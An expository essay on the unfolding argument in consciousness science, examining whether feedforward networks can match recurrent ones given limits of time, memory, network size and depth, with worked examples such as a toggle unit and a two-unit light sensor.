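# Size, timing and physical-realizability objections to unfolding recurrent networks

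## What unfolding is and what the argument needs from it

The unfolding argument concerns which theories of consciousness an experiment could ever support. It targets causal-structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) concludes that these theories are either false or outside science. It bases this on the claim that for any neural network with feedback loops, there is another network without loops that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Replacing the looped network with the loop-free one is called unfolding. Critics have answered that the replacement works only for a limited time, or only with an absurdly large network. How much this weakens the argument depends on how close a match the argument requires, which the original paper leaves somewhat unclear.

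### Two small networks

In the simplest networks, each unit is either on or off and updates at every time step based on the inputs and units that connect to it. A network is recurrent if some unit's activity can influence its own later activity through a path of connections, including a direct connection to itself, and feedforward otherwise.

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, describe a pair of two-unit light sensors that differ in this way. In the recurrent sensor, a detector D receives two external light signals and one connection from a second unit, P. All three inputs have strength 1, and D comes on when at least two of them are active. P copies D one step later, so while P is on, D needs only one light signal to come on instead of two. In the feedforward sensor, D responds only to the light signals and passes its value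 to an output unit, O, which sends nothing back.

The loop gives the first sensor a memory, and a surprisingly long one. Suppose that each connection takes one time step, and let x(t) be the number of lights shining at step t. Since P(t) = D(t−1), the rule for the detector is:

D(t+1) = 1 if x(t) + D(t−1) ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

If both lights shine for two steps and then only one stays on, D stays on for as long as that light does. If the same sensor starts with both units off and receives only one light throughout, D never comes on. The present input is the same in both cases, but the outputs differ because of the earlier flash of both lights, which may be arbitrarily far in the past. The sensor's state, meaning everything about it at one moment that affects its later behaviour, consists only of the values of D and P, and these can preserve a trace of the flash indefinitely.

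### Why feedforward systems come out unconscious

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, identifies the amount of consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, define Φ as how much a system's cause-effect structure changes under the partition that changes it least. If some partition changes nothing, Φ is zero. The relevant partitions are one-way cuts, which sever the connections from one part to another but not those in the opposite direction. No connection runs from O to D in the feedforward sensor, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero.

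Under IIT, no feedforward network is conscious, whatever its size. Oizumi and colleagues reason that the input layer has no causes inside the system and the output layer has no effects inside it, so neither can belong to a conscious whole. The same then applies to the outermost layers of whatever remains. But their recurrent sensor has a Φ of 1, so under IIT it is minimally conscious.

Doerig and colleagues add that, according to IIT, recurrent systems always have Φ above zero. This is too strong, since *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) describes feedback as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness in the theory. The error does little harm to the argument, which requires only that feedforward systems have zero Φ and that the recurrent system being compared has positive Φ.

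The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory (RPT) has no counterpart to Φ. According to RPT, the first sweep of activity through the visual system is unconscious, and consciousness begins when signals from higher areas return and interact with the neurons the sweep activated. Its supporters point to experiments in which activity in the primary visual cortex rose after about 100 milliseconds when a person consciously saw a figure. The rise was missing under anaesthesia, or when a second image masked the figure.

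Whether RPT is a causal-structure theory is open to dispute. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that RPT's recurrence requirement can be read as applying to the algorithm and not to the wiring. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the same distinction and identifies a version of RPT in which the actual physical causal structure matters. The unfolding argument threatens only that version, because a feedforward network can carry out a recurrent algorithm without any loops in its wiring.

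### The four premises

Doerig and colleagues set the argument out in four premises, which later writers cite by number:

- P1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it bases on people's reports of what they experience.
- P2. Every recurrent system has feedforward counterparts that share its input-output function, and every feedforward system likewise has recurrent ones.
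- P3. If two systems have identical input-output functions, no experiment that relies on physical measurement can distinguish them, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
- P4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as an indicator of consciousness from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is the very thing they are trying to find.

The argument concludes that RPT is either false or impossible to support by experiment. By P2 there is a feedforward system that gives exactly the reports a human subject gives in the visual cortex experiments, including the report of having seen the figure. If a defender of RPT accepts that this system is conscious, the theory is false. If the defender insists that it is unconscious, no experiment could support that verdict, because every relevant result is the same for both systems, and the only reason left to believe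 it is a prior belief in RPT. The same dilemma faces IIT, whose supporters cite the finding that a practical stand-in for Φ is low in coma and high in wakefulness.

Brain stimulation doesn't avoid the argument either. Doerig and colleagues count electrodes and magnetic pulses as further inputs, so an experiment that uses them still tests an input-output function.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a recurrent network of four noisy units, with a Φ of 0.28 bits, to a feedforward chain with a Φ of zero. At their response delay, both networks had the same probability of each output given each input, so an experimenter who set the input and read the output at that delay could not tell them apart, however many trials she ran. Recording from one interior unit would identify the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. P3 makes an exception for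 such recordings, but P4 blocks their use because they would show only which network has the loops. To conclude that this network is the conscious one, a researcher must already have linked loops to consciousness.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, dispute P3 and P4 on the ground that a science confined to input-output evidence is closer to behaviourism than to the functionalism that the argument's proponents profess. Their objection is about method, whereas P2 is a claim about what exists, and mathematics can help a good deal in determining whether it is true.

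### What the second premise leaves out

The input-output function of a device without memory maps each input to one output, but the output of a device like the recurrent sensor depends on the whole history of inputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) allows for this by defining the behaviour of a state x as a complete table with one entry for every finite string of inputs w, however long. Each entry is the output the system gives at the end of w when it starts in x.

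P2 has two readings. On the strong reading, every recurrent network has a single feedforward equivalent that agrees with it on every input string of every length. On the weak reading, for any chosen horizon (the number of time steps for which the match must hold), there is a feedforward network that agrees with the original up to that point, and a longer match requires a different network. He and colleagues assert the weak version, that a feedforward twin exists "at any chosen horizon", but P2 as worded doesn't mention a horizon.

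The light sensor example shows that the readings do differ. In a finite feedforward network with fixed delays, an input can affect the output only for as many steps as the longest path through the network takes. After that, the network gives the same output whether or not there was a double flash, so its output is wrong in one of the two cases.

The argument seems to need more than the weak reading, because Doerig and colleagues don't rely only on short experiments. P3 is about experiments, and those end. A trial in a masking study, where a subject sees a brief arrow and presses a button, is over quickly. But Doerig and colleagues also imagine a surgeon who replaces the brain's recurrent system for processing sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same trains of nerve impulses as the original system, so the patient goes on describing rain and music exactly as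 before. Such an implant would have to keep working for the rest of the patient's life. Doerig and colleagues then extend the idea to entire feedforward brains.

The unfolded network would also have to fit in the patient's head, and P2 sets no bound on size beyond the requirement, mentioned in passing, that the number of neurons be finite. The paper grants that feedforward networks generally need many more neurons than recurrent ones, and that unfolded brains are impractical. It replies that the failure to observe an unfolded cortex does not by itself call the argument into question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* is blunter about the resources needed and grants the imitation "in principle with unbounded computational resources".

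P2 does not mention learning either. A patient with the implant would meet new voices and learn to recognise them. In a brain, such learning involves plasticity, in which the network's own activity changes its connection strengths while it runs. These changing strengths are part of the system's state, so an equivalent has to reproduce their effects too. P2 also does not distinguish a mathematical network, which moves in discrete steps, from a physical system such as a piece of cortex. It refers to "systems", but the theorems cited for it are about idealised networks.

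Part of the vagueness arises because there are several ways to obtain an equivalent, each with its own weaknesses. Unrolling makes one copy of the recurrent network for each time step and connects each copy to the next, so that a loop in the original becomes a path from an earlier copy to a later one. A sliding window holds the last k inputs in a chain of delays and computes each output from those inputs alone. The third way reproduces only the original's input-output function, not its internal workings. It uses either a general approximator, which is a feedforward network with connection strengths tuned until its outputs are close enough to the original's, or a lookup table that lists an output for every input history.

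Usher and colleagues discuss Blockhead, a robot imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that behaves like a person by looking up each response in an enormous stored list. Although the name "unfolding" suggests unrolling, Doerig and colleagues base P2 on theorems about general approximators.

### What defenders of integrated information theory had already accepted

The theory's defenders already knew that feedforward equivalents exist. Oizumi and colleagues had published an example five years earlier, constructing a feedforward network with no Φ and the same input-output behaviour as a strongly integrated network, which had a Φ of 0.76 in the state they depict. They concluded that input-output behaviour alone is not enough to establish whether a system is conscious.

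The match covers "at least 4 time steps", or 9⁴ = 6,561 possible input sequences. The feedforward version stores past steps by passing the state of each relevant element down a chain of nodes, with one node for each step. This requires many more elements and connections than the original has. The signal also has more layers to cross, so the example assumes that some transitions in the feedforward network happen faster than those in the recurrent one. The example was offered only as a demonstration of principle, and a network that matches four time steps is far from a feedforward brain.

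In the same year, Tononi and Koch conceded the general point that any neural network with feedback has a feedforward counterpart that approximates its input-output relationships. They limited this to computations "bounded by a maximal time-step" and noted that the counterpart will generally have many more nodes and connections. They also imagined a feedforward system, under the same time limit, that replicates the behaviour of the human brain and passes the Turing test with a Φ of zero, and they called it a "perfect" zombie. Both qualifications also appear in the 2015 journal version, *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*.

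*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a later restatement of the theory, grants that a feedforward architecture can implement the behaviour of "any (discrete) recurrent system". It omits the earlier time limit and adds the word "discrete", so the concession does not cover systems that change continuously.

Doerig and colleagues describe the facts behind unfolding as uncontroversial and widely accepted, including by proponents of IIT. That is fair if the claim is just that equivalents exist. But Tononi and Koch accepted a bounded claim in 2014, and P2 leaves out the bound.

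Four objections start from these omissions. A feedforward equivalent matches the original only for a limited time, so a long enough experiment would reveal a difference. For a system as large as a brain, the equivalent would need more units than anyone could build. A feedforward network with fixed connections cannot reproduce one whose connections change as it runs. And a brain changes in continuous time, while the standard constructions copy only networks that update in discrete steps.

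## How long a feedforward network can match a recurrent one

### Unrolling a network for three steps

A recurrent network that moves in discrete steps applies the same rule again and again. If x(t) is its state at step t and u(t) is the input that arrives at that step, the rule is:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Here f stands for the combined effect of all the network's units and connections. Starting from a state x(0), the first three updates are:

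x(1) = f(x(0), u(0))

x(2) = f(x(1), u(1))

x(3) = f(x(2), u(2)).

Substituting the first line into the second, and the result into the third, gives:

x(3) = f(f(f(x(0), u(0)), u(1)), u(2)).

The recurrent network uses the same units for all three applications of f. Unrolling gives each application its own copy of those units. The first copy computes x(1) and passes it to the second, which computes x(2) and passes it to the third. No copy sends anything back to an earlier one, so the result is a feedforward network, and its x(3) equals the original's for any three inputs.

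At the fourth step, the recurrent network computes x(4) = f(x(3), u(3)) with the units it already has. The unrolled network has only three copies of those units, so it cannot perform this computation. A fourth copy would let it produce x(4), but it would then fail at the fifth step.

In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) claim a feedforward equivalent only for recurrent networks that finish their task in a finite number of steps. Their example is a visual system with three areas, unrolled for three time steps. Other networks have no set number of steps. One image classifier they describe runs until its confidence passes a threshold, so it stops earlier on easy images than on hard ones. A feedforward copy needs enough layers for the slowest image, so no number of layers is enough if the classifier's running time has no limit.

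### Running the copy in real time

The derivation treats the three inputs as if they were all available together, but in an experiment they arrive one after another. Suppose that each copy takes one step to compute and that every copy receives the current input. At step 0 the first copy combines x(0) with u(0). At step 1 the second copy combines the result with u(1), and at step 2 the third copy combines that result with u(2). The original's current state therefore moves down the network by one copy per step, and each copy updates it only once, using the input for that step. After the third copy, no copy is left to update the state.

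The copies keep working after that, and the first copy starts a new run from x(0) at every step. At step 4, the third copy holds the state that the original would have reached if it had started from x(0) one step late and received only u(1), u(2) and u(3). From then on, the third copy holds the state the original would have if it had been reset to x(0) three steps earlier.

A sliding window gives the same kind of memory more directly. The first unit in its chain of delays copies the current input, the second copies whatever the first held one step before, and so on. The window can operate indefinitely without running out of layers, but an input can no longer affect anything once it has passed the end of the chain.

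Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, define a feedforward model as one whose prediction at each step depends only on some finite number of recent inputs. They concede that this may stretch the term, but any finite network of fixed delays without loops fits the definition, because its longest path limits how long an input can affect the output. The definition assumes that no single component stores a state of its own.

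Doerig and colleagues themselves give an example of a feedforward network that runs out of layers. They want to show that their argument does not undermine global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Descriptions of the theory usually involve highly recurrent areas at the front and sides of the brain, which can keep a content active. Doerig and colleagues replace these areas with a stack of feedforward layers, each of which copies its activity to the next. A content moves down the stack, and other processes can consult it at whichever layer it has reached.

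Copying a content from layer to layer does perform the broadcasting that the theory requires, but only until the last layer. If each copy takes 10 milliseconds, a stack of 100 layers holds the content for one second. A person can keep a phone number in mind for a minute by repeating it, and can continue for another minute if necessary. The stack would need 6,000 layers for the first minute and another 6,000 for the second, so its builder would have to decide in advance how long any thought could last.

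### A toggle that no feedforward network can follow

One could hope that a cleverer feedforward design would avoid the limit. A very small network shows that none can. Consider a toggle, a single unit that flips whenever its input is 1 and otherwise stays as it is. Starting from 0, it gives the following results for two different sequences of four inputs:

| Inputs | State after four steps | What a window of three sees |
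|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feedforward network with a window of three steps receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output, which is wrong in one of them. A longer window does not help. With a window of k steps, the network receives k zeros whether the full input is a 1 followed by k zeros or a string of k+1 zeros, but these two inputs leave the toggle in different states.

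Allowing an approximate match does not help either. If the network gives the same output for both sequences, and the correct outputs are 0 and 1, its error is at least one half on one of them, however many units it has.

The toggle is harder to match than the light sensor from Oizumi and colleagues, whose state no longer depends on an early flash if both lights go out for two steps. The toggle's state records whether the number of 1s since the start is odd or even, so changing any one input changes every later state, whatever inputs follow. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, a feedforward network whose sliding window leaves out even one of them can only guess the toggle's state.

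The toggle also fails the window test when its input stays at 1. It alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely, but a feedforward network reading a sliding window soon receives only 1s, and its output is then constant. A finite feedforward network with fixed delays cannot sustain an oscillation by itself. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) recommends such approximations for tasks like rejecting noise, but also warns that they are inaccurate when the recurrent network oscillates or is unstable.

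This matters for binocular rivalry, one of the examples in the unfolding argument. In rivalry, each eye sees a different image, and the viewer's experience switches between them every few seconds although the images stay the same. Doerig and colleagues say that if a recurrent network shows rivalry, some feedforward network does too. A feedforward network can reproduce the switches if its horizon covers the whole viewing session, because the moment when the images appeared is still within its memory. If the session outlasts the horizon and the input is constant, the switching stops. Eye movements or noise could restart it, but they would then be supplying the changes that the recurrent network generates internally.

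### Which networks have an exact equivalent

By the 1960s, computer scientists had worked out exactly which machines a loop-free network can copy without a time limit. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to its inputs, and a finite network of on/off units is one example. Perles, Rabin and Shamir (1963), in *The Theory of Definite Automata*, call an automaton definite if there is a fixed number k such that its action depends only on the last k inputs. Steinby (1969), in *On Definite Automata and Related Systems*, describes it as already well known that an automaton is definite if and only if a loop-free network can realise it. He traces the idea to McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, which described loop-free nets of idealised neurons in logical terms.

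A simple procedure, which Steinby takes from Perles and colleagues, tests whether a machine is definite. It first merges any states that no sequence of future inputs could distinguish. It then merges two states that have the same successor for each input, and repeats this step until no such pair remains. The machine is definite if only one state is left.

A chain of two delay units has four states (00, 01, 10 and 11, with the older input written first). The next input pushes out the older digit, so 00 and 10 have the same successors, and so do 01 and 11. Merging each pair leaves two states. These now have the same successors too, so a second round leaves one state, and the machine is definite with k = 2. In the toggle, an input of 0 keeps the current state and an input of 1 flips it. The two states therefore always have different successors, and the procedure stops without merging them.

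The procedure also limits how long a definite machine's memory can be. Each round removes at least one state, so a definite machine with n states is reduced to a single state after at most n−1 rounds, and its last n−1 inputs are enough to determine its state. If an n-state machine can retain a trace of some input for longer than that, it is not definite, and some input sequences allow it to retain a trace forever.

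The strong reading of P2, that one feedforward equivalent works for all time, holds for definite machines only. The weak reading still holds, because unrolling gives an exact match for any number of steps fixed in advance.

### Networks that forget gradually

Few systems with continuously varying activity are definite, because the effect of an old input can become very small without ever reaching zero. For many that are not, a sliding window of recent inputs still gives a good enough approximation at every moment, however long the system runs.

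Consider a unit that keeps 95% of its value at each step and adds the new input:

x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + u(t), with u(t) between 0 and 1.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives:

x(t) = u(t−1) + 0.95 u(t−2) + 0.95² u(t−3) + …

Each further step into the past reduces an input's weight by 5%, so after 90 steps the weight has fallen to 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The unit's value can never exceed 1/(1−0.95) = 20, so a 90-step window leaves out inputs that together contribute at most about 0.2. This limit is the same at step 100 and step 100 million. Each tenfold reduction in the error requires only 45 more steps.

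Miller and Hardt prove this for a large class of recurrent networks, which they call stable. A network is stable if, whenever two copies of it in different states receive the same input, the distance between their states shrinks by at least a fixed factor λ, where λ is less than 1. The window needed to keep the error below ε is:

k ≥ log(C / ((1−λ)ε)) / log(1/λ),

where C depends on how large the inputs are and how strongly they affect the state and the output. With λ = 0.95, C = 1 and an error of 0.2, the formula gives the 90 steps found above. It also shows how quickly the window grows as forgetting slows down. A unit that keeps 99.9% of its value needs about 4,600 steps to reduce old influences to 1%. For the toggle, the two states never come any closer together, so λ would have to be 1, and no finite window is long enough.

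In a stable recurrent network, distant inputs have almost no effect, and Miller and Hardt state that stable models cannot have long-term memory. They tested how much this matters by training recurrent networks on four kinds of sequence, then retraining them under a constraint that forced them to be stable. For simple recurrent networks, the constraint made almost no difference. For long short-term memory networks, whose units have a mechanism for retaining information, it made no difference in modelling Bach chorales and very little in labelling the words of travel queries. But on next-word prediction, their perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better) rose from 95.7 to 113.2.

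That gap is weak evidence that language needs unlimited memory, since the unconstrained networks also behaved stably on the data they were given. The experiments suggest that a network can have loops, and even be formally unstable, but use the loops only for what a sliding window could also do. Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* that a recurrent network shrinks distances between states in this way if its connection weights are sufficiently small and its units have a response that levels off.

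The unfolding argument needs only the outputs to match, but stability is a property of a network's internal states. Hanson and Raginsky (2019), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets*, point out that adding an unstable unit with no effect on the output makes a network unstable without making its behaviour any harder to copy. They therefore define the relevant property, approximately finite memory, in terms of input and output alone. A system has this property if, for any tolerance ε, there is some m such that setting all inputs older than m steps to zero never changes the output by more than ε. The same m has to work for every permitted input sequence and at every time.

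Their main theorem is that, given that property, for any chosen error there is a single sliding-window network that stays within that error of the original for all time. The theorem assumes that the inputs stay within a fixed range, that the output depends continuously on them, and that the system's rule does not change with time. The proof divides the permitted error into two parts. The first covers the effect of ignoring inputs older than m steps. The second covers the feedforward network's error in computing a function of the m+1 inputs in the window, which a sufficiently large network can make as small as required. Since the window always contains the same number of inputs, this second error does not grow over time.

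In *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, Boyd and Chua (1985) had already reached this kind of result for systems with fading memory, in which the effect of old inputs on present output shrinks towards zero. They noted that previous approximation results held only "over finite time intervals", and proved that with fading memory the approximation holds for all time. Hanson and Raginsky cite a later proof that fading memory is equivalent to approximately finite memory plus the continuity condition.

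Fading memory is common, but systems that settle into one of several lasting states lack it. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, observed that the class of circuits with fading memory is very wide but excludes those with "truly nonlinear behavior". Neither the toggle nor the light sensor has fading memory.

### What the cited theorems cover

Doerig and colleagues base P2 on two approximation theorems. The first, published by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White in 1989, is about feedforward networks and does not involve time. It implies that a feedforward network with enough units can approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs as closely as desired, as long as each input stays within a bounded range.

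Applying the theorem to a recurrent network requires choosing a number of steps, T, and treating the T successive inputs as separate inputs that are all available at the end. If the rule f is continuous, the output after T steps is a continuous function of T numbers, and the theorem guarantees a feedforward network that approximates it. The output after T+1 steps is a function of T+1 numbers, so the theorem guarantees a different network for it. The theorem does not guarantee a single network that works for every T, and the toggle is a case where no such network exists.

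Image recognition fits the theorem well because a picture is a fixed set of numbers. Doerig and colleagues also list spike trains (the sequences of impulses that nerve cells send) among the things a feedforward network can process, but these fit the theorem only if their length is specified.

The second theorem, published by Schäfer and Zimmermann in 2006, is about what recurrent networks can approximate. It is relevant to the undisputed part of P2, that feedforward systems have recurrent counterparts. However long a run it covers, it does not show that any recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart. The toggle is itself a recurrent network, so a theorem about the power of recurrent networks only adds to what feedforward networks have to match.

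Tononi and Koch rely on the same 1989 theorem in *Consciousness*, and they state its scope more accurately than P2 does because they include a time limit.

The 1989 theorem does imply a match of unlimited duration if the system has fading memory, meaning that its behaviour depends less and less on old inputs. According to *The identification of nonlinear discrete-time fading-memory systems using neural network models*, approximating such a system reduces to approximating continuous functions on compact sets (for lists of numbers, closed and bounded sets). The theorem solves that problem. A defender of P2 who wants the strong reading therefore has to add the premise that brains have fading memory.

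### Finite experiments and old memories

A defender can also accept the time limit but reply that it makes no difference, because every experiment ends. If a session lasts T steps, some feedforward network with a horizon of at least T gives the same reports as the human subject throughout. All the evidence researchers have so far observed for RPT or IIT comes from finite sessions, and for each session some feedforward network would have produced the same data.

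This reply works if the experiment is fixed first and the network is chosen to suit it. If the network is fixed first, an experimenter can keep testing until she passes its horizon, and for something like the toggle she will then find a difference. But it is hard to see how that difference would help a causal-structure theory. It would show that this network had a shorter memory than the original. A feedforward network with more layers would have passed the same test, also without loops.

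Memories formed before the session are more troublesome. Suppose that during a one-minute session, an experimenter asks a fifty-year-old woman to describe the street where she lived when she was ten. Her answer depends on inputs from forty years earlier, which a sliding window that covers only the session does not include.

Appealing to fading memory doesn't avoid this problem, because the length of the window depends on how fast memories weaken. If the influence of an event on what someone says halves every ten years, it takes about 66 years to fall to 1%. The theorems for fading memory would then apply, but the window would have to cover most of a human life. A memory that someone refreshes by recalling it may not fade at any such steady rate.

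There are two ways to build a feedforward network that describes the street correctly. One is to begin the unrolling in the woman's childhood, so that the network receives everything she saw and heard from then on. At 10 milliseconds per step, forty years come to about 126 billion steps. The other is to begin at the start of the session and put the memory into x(0), her state at that moment, which includes any connection strengths that her childhood altered. The first copy in the unrolled network takes this state as a set of constants, so the network describes the street without ever receiving input from it.

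With the second method, the reply holds for the length of the session. The method also fits Kanai and Ma's definition of behaviour, a table of a system's outputs for every input string, given its starting state. Doerig and colleagues claim the same kind of match for their feedforward brains, which would describe having memories in the same words as a human. But the builder has to know the woman's complete state at the start of the session, and the network matches her only from that moment. A network built the same way a week earlier, with a horizon of one hour, would contain no information about the week in between.

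Once its horizon has passed, an unrolled network always acts as if someone had reset the original network a fixed number of steps earlier, as the three-step example showed. With a horizon of one hour, it would go on describing its childhood street indefinitely, because the street is in x(0), but it would lose every new event an hour after it happened. It would resemble a patient with severe amnesia who cannot form lasting new memories. An experimenter could expose this with a simple test, by telling it a word and asking for the word two hours later.

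The defender can answer this too by choosing a longer horizon, since no experiment on a person can outlast that person. An unrolled network that starts from a newborn's state and has a horizon of 120 years would pass the two-hour test and every other test that anyone could carry out on the human it copies, in any order. With the same 10-millisecond steps, it would need about 380 billion copies of the brain's network, one for each step. P2 requires only a finite number of neurons, so for any brain that really does work in discrete steps, the time limit doesn't refute P2 and only affects how large the network must be.

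## How large the feedforward equivalent must be

The 380 billion copies in the last example come from unrolling. Other ways of building a feedforward equivalent give very different sizes, and objections about size often don't distinguish between them. Unrolling a human brain over one second takes about 10¹⁴ units, while a lookup table covering one second of a single on/off input takes about 10³⁰¹ entries.

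### Unrolling grows in proportion to time

A recurrent network with n units, run for T steps, unrolls into T copies of n units each, or nT units in all. The number of connections also grows in proportion to T, because each connection is repeated once per copy. When the unrolled network runs in real time, the current state moves to the next copy at each step, so the output has to come from a different copy each time. A marker signal that travels with the state can switch on the output of the copy that holds it. This adds only a few units per copy.

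The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each neuron counts as one unit and each step lasts one millisecond, roughly the length of a nerve impulse, then unfolding one second of activity takes 1,000 copies of the network, or 8.6 × 10¹³ units. Eighty years take about 2.5 × 10¹² copies, or 2 × 10²³ units. If every copy took up as much room as a brain, about 1.3 litres, the network for one second would fill 1.3 cubic metres, and the network for eighty years would fill a cube about 1.5 kilometres on each side.

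These figures depend on several assumptions. Because the growth is linear, using steps of 10 milliseconds would make the network ten times smaller. Only about 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, so unrolling the cortex alone would take about a fifth as many units. But a real neuron may do more than one simple unit can, and if imitating it takes 1,000 units, every total rises a thousandfold. The figures also assume that connection strengths are fixed.

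The length of the horizon is the assumption that matters most. The lifetime figure applies only if the network must keep a trace of everything since birth. A circuit whose memory fades within half a second needs only 500 copies, however long it runs, because its state half a second ago has almost no effect on what it does now.

Doerig and colleagues note that their argument can be scaled down from the whole brain to the smallest part that a given theory considers relevant to consciousness. If that part were a circuit of 100,000 neurons with a half-second memory, its unrolled version would have 50 million units, less than a tenth of one per cent of the number of neurons in a brain. An implant of that size might well fit in a skull. The kilometre-wide cube would be needed only to unroll the whole brain for a lifetime, and the sound-processing implant in their own example would be much smaller.

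### Lookup tables grow exponentially

If b bits arrive at each step, a lookup table needs an entry for each of the 2^(bT) possible histories of T steps. With one bit per millisecond, one second allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰¹, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A realistic input would be much larger than one bit, since each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre either fires or stays silent in each millisecond, one eye allows 2^(10⁹) histories in one second.

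An extra millisecond adds 86 billion units to the unrolled brain, a 0.1% increase for the one-second network. It doubles the size of the lookup table, even with only one bit of input per millisecond. The objection that feedforward equivalents are exponentially large therefore applies to lookup tables but not to unrolled networks.

The exponential figure assumes that every history needs a separate entry. A person lives through only one history, but nobody knows in advance which one, and a network with the same input-output function has to be right on all of them. The table can shrink because many histories lead to the same behaviour. The toggle from the previous section has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories over 1,000 steps, but they fall into two groups, those with an odd number of 1s and those with an even number. Unrolling takes advantage of this automatically, because each copy passes on only the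 current state.

### Networks with a single hidden layer

The 1989 theorem on which P2 relies guarantees a feedforward network with as few as one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. It doesn't say how wide that layer must be. For some functions the answer is exponentially wide, and a small recurrent network is enough to produce such a function. Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply this rule repeatedly:

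x(t+1) = 2x(t) if x(t) ≤ 1/2, and 2 − 2x(t) otherwise.

Two rectified linear units (ReLUs) can compute the rule. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. After one step, a graph of the result against the starting value is a triangle made of two straight pieces. Each further step doubles the number of pieces, so after 30 steps the graph is a zigzag with 2³⁰ pieces, just over a billion.

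The unrolled network has 30 layers of two units, or 60 units. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU can add only one bend to the graph, so matching the zigzag exactly takes more than a billion units. Accepting an approximate match doesn't reduce that number much, because a straight piece that runs across several teeth of the zigzag cannot follow both their rising and falling sides.

Matus Telgarsky turned this idea into a general theorem in 2016. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states it, for every sufficiently large L there is a function that a ReLU network with on the order of L² layers and L² units can compute, but that no network with at most L layers and 2^L units can approximate to a certain fixed accuracy. With L = 100, the deep network has something like 10,000 units, while a network of 100 layers cannot approximate the function even with 10³⁰. The deep network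 is small because it repeats the same module, as a recurrent network does. In the version in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the deep network for a function of d inputs has only d + 4 distinct parameters, however many layers it has.

The exponential gap can appear with a much smaller difference in depth. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proves such a gap between two-layer and three-layer networks, for functions less jagged than Telgarsky's.

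None of this shows that the functions a brain computes need such large shallow networks. Telgarsky's zigzag is extremely steep. After 30 steps, changing the starting value by one part in a billion can move the result from 0 to 1, and few things that people do seem to require such sensitivity. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that a computer can calculate efficiently and that never become too steep. It finds that proving an exponential gap for these functions is very hard once the shallower network has six or more layers. The proof would have to overcome the natural-proofs barrier, which blocks most known methods of showing that a circuit must be large. So it remains open whether a brain's input-output function has a compact equivalent with, say, ten layers. The theorems do show that a shallow equivalent won't always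 be of manageable size.

### When depth can grow more slowly than time

Unrolling uses one copy of the network per step because each state depends on the one before. A feedforward equivalent can often shorten this chain by working out what a stretch of inputs does to every possible state, without waiting to know which state the network is actually in.

In the toggle, an input of 0 means "keep" and an input of 1 means "flip". Two flips amount to a keep, and a flip and a keep amount to a flip. Eight inputs can therefore be combined in pairs into four instructions, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. A thousand inputs take ten rounds.

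The same method works for any network with finitely many states. Each input has a table that lists the next state for every current state. Oizumi and colleagues' light sensor has four states, given by the values of its detector D and its second unit P. When one light is on, D and P swap values at each step, so the sensor returns to its starting state after two steps, and also after a thousand. We can work this out from the tables without tracking the sensor through every step.

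Computer scientists call this method parallel prefix computation. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) applied it to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes a whole sequence through a fixed stack of layers, without recurrence. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any finite-state machine with a number of layers proportional to log T. They call such solutions shortcuts, and found that transformers learn them in ordinary training. However, the learned shortcuts did poorly on sequences of lengths not seen in training.

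In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) give a construction that uses exactly 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers to decide whether a sequence of length n belongs to a regular language, a set of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. The brackets mean rounding up. The construction needs 45 layers for 1,000 steps and 173 for 2.5 trillion, the number of milliseconds in 80 years.

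To compare depth and width in practice, they also trained transformers to track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, a task with 60 possible states, and recorded the longest sequence on which each network stayed at least 95% accurate. Adding about five layers doubled that length, while doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven steps. If the width trend continued far beyond the widths they tested, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2¹⁴⁵ to handle 1,000 steps.

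The 173-layer transformer for a lifetime would still be very large, because each layer has a position for every step in the sequence, which comes to 2.5 trillion positions per layer. Combining T inputs in pairs also takes T − 1 combinations, in any order. The method reduces the time needed to compute an answer once all the inputs are in, but the amount of hardware still grows at least in proportion to T.

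### The cost in number of states

Each combination also requires more units when the network has more states. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the width of some layers grows with the square of the number of states. This hardly matters for the toggle, which has two states, but a network of n on/off units can have up to 2ⁿ states.

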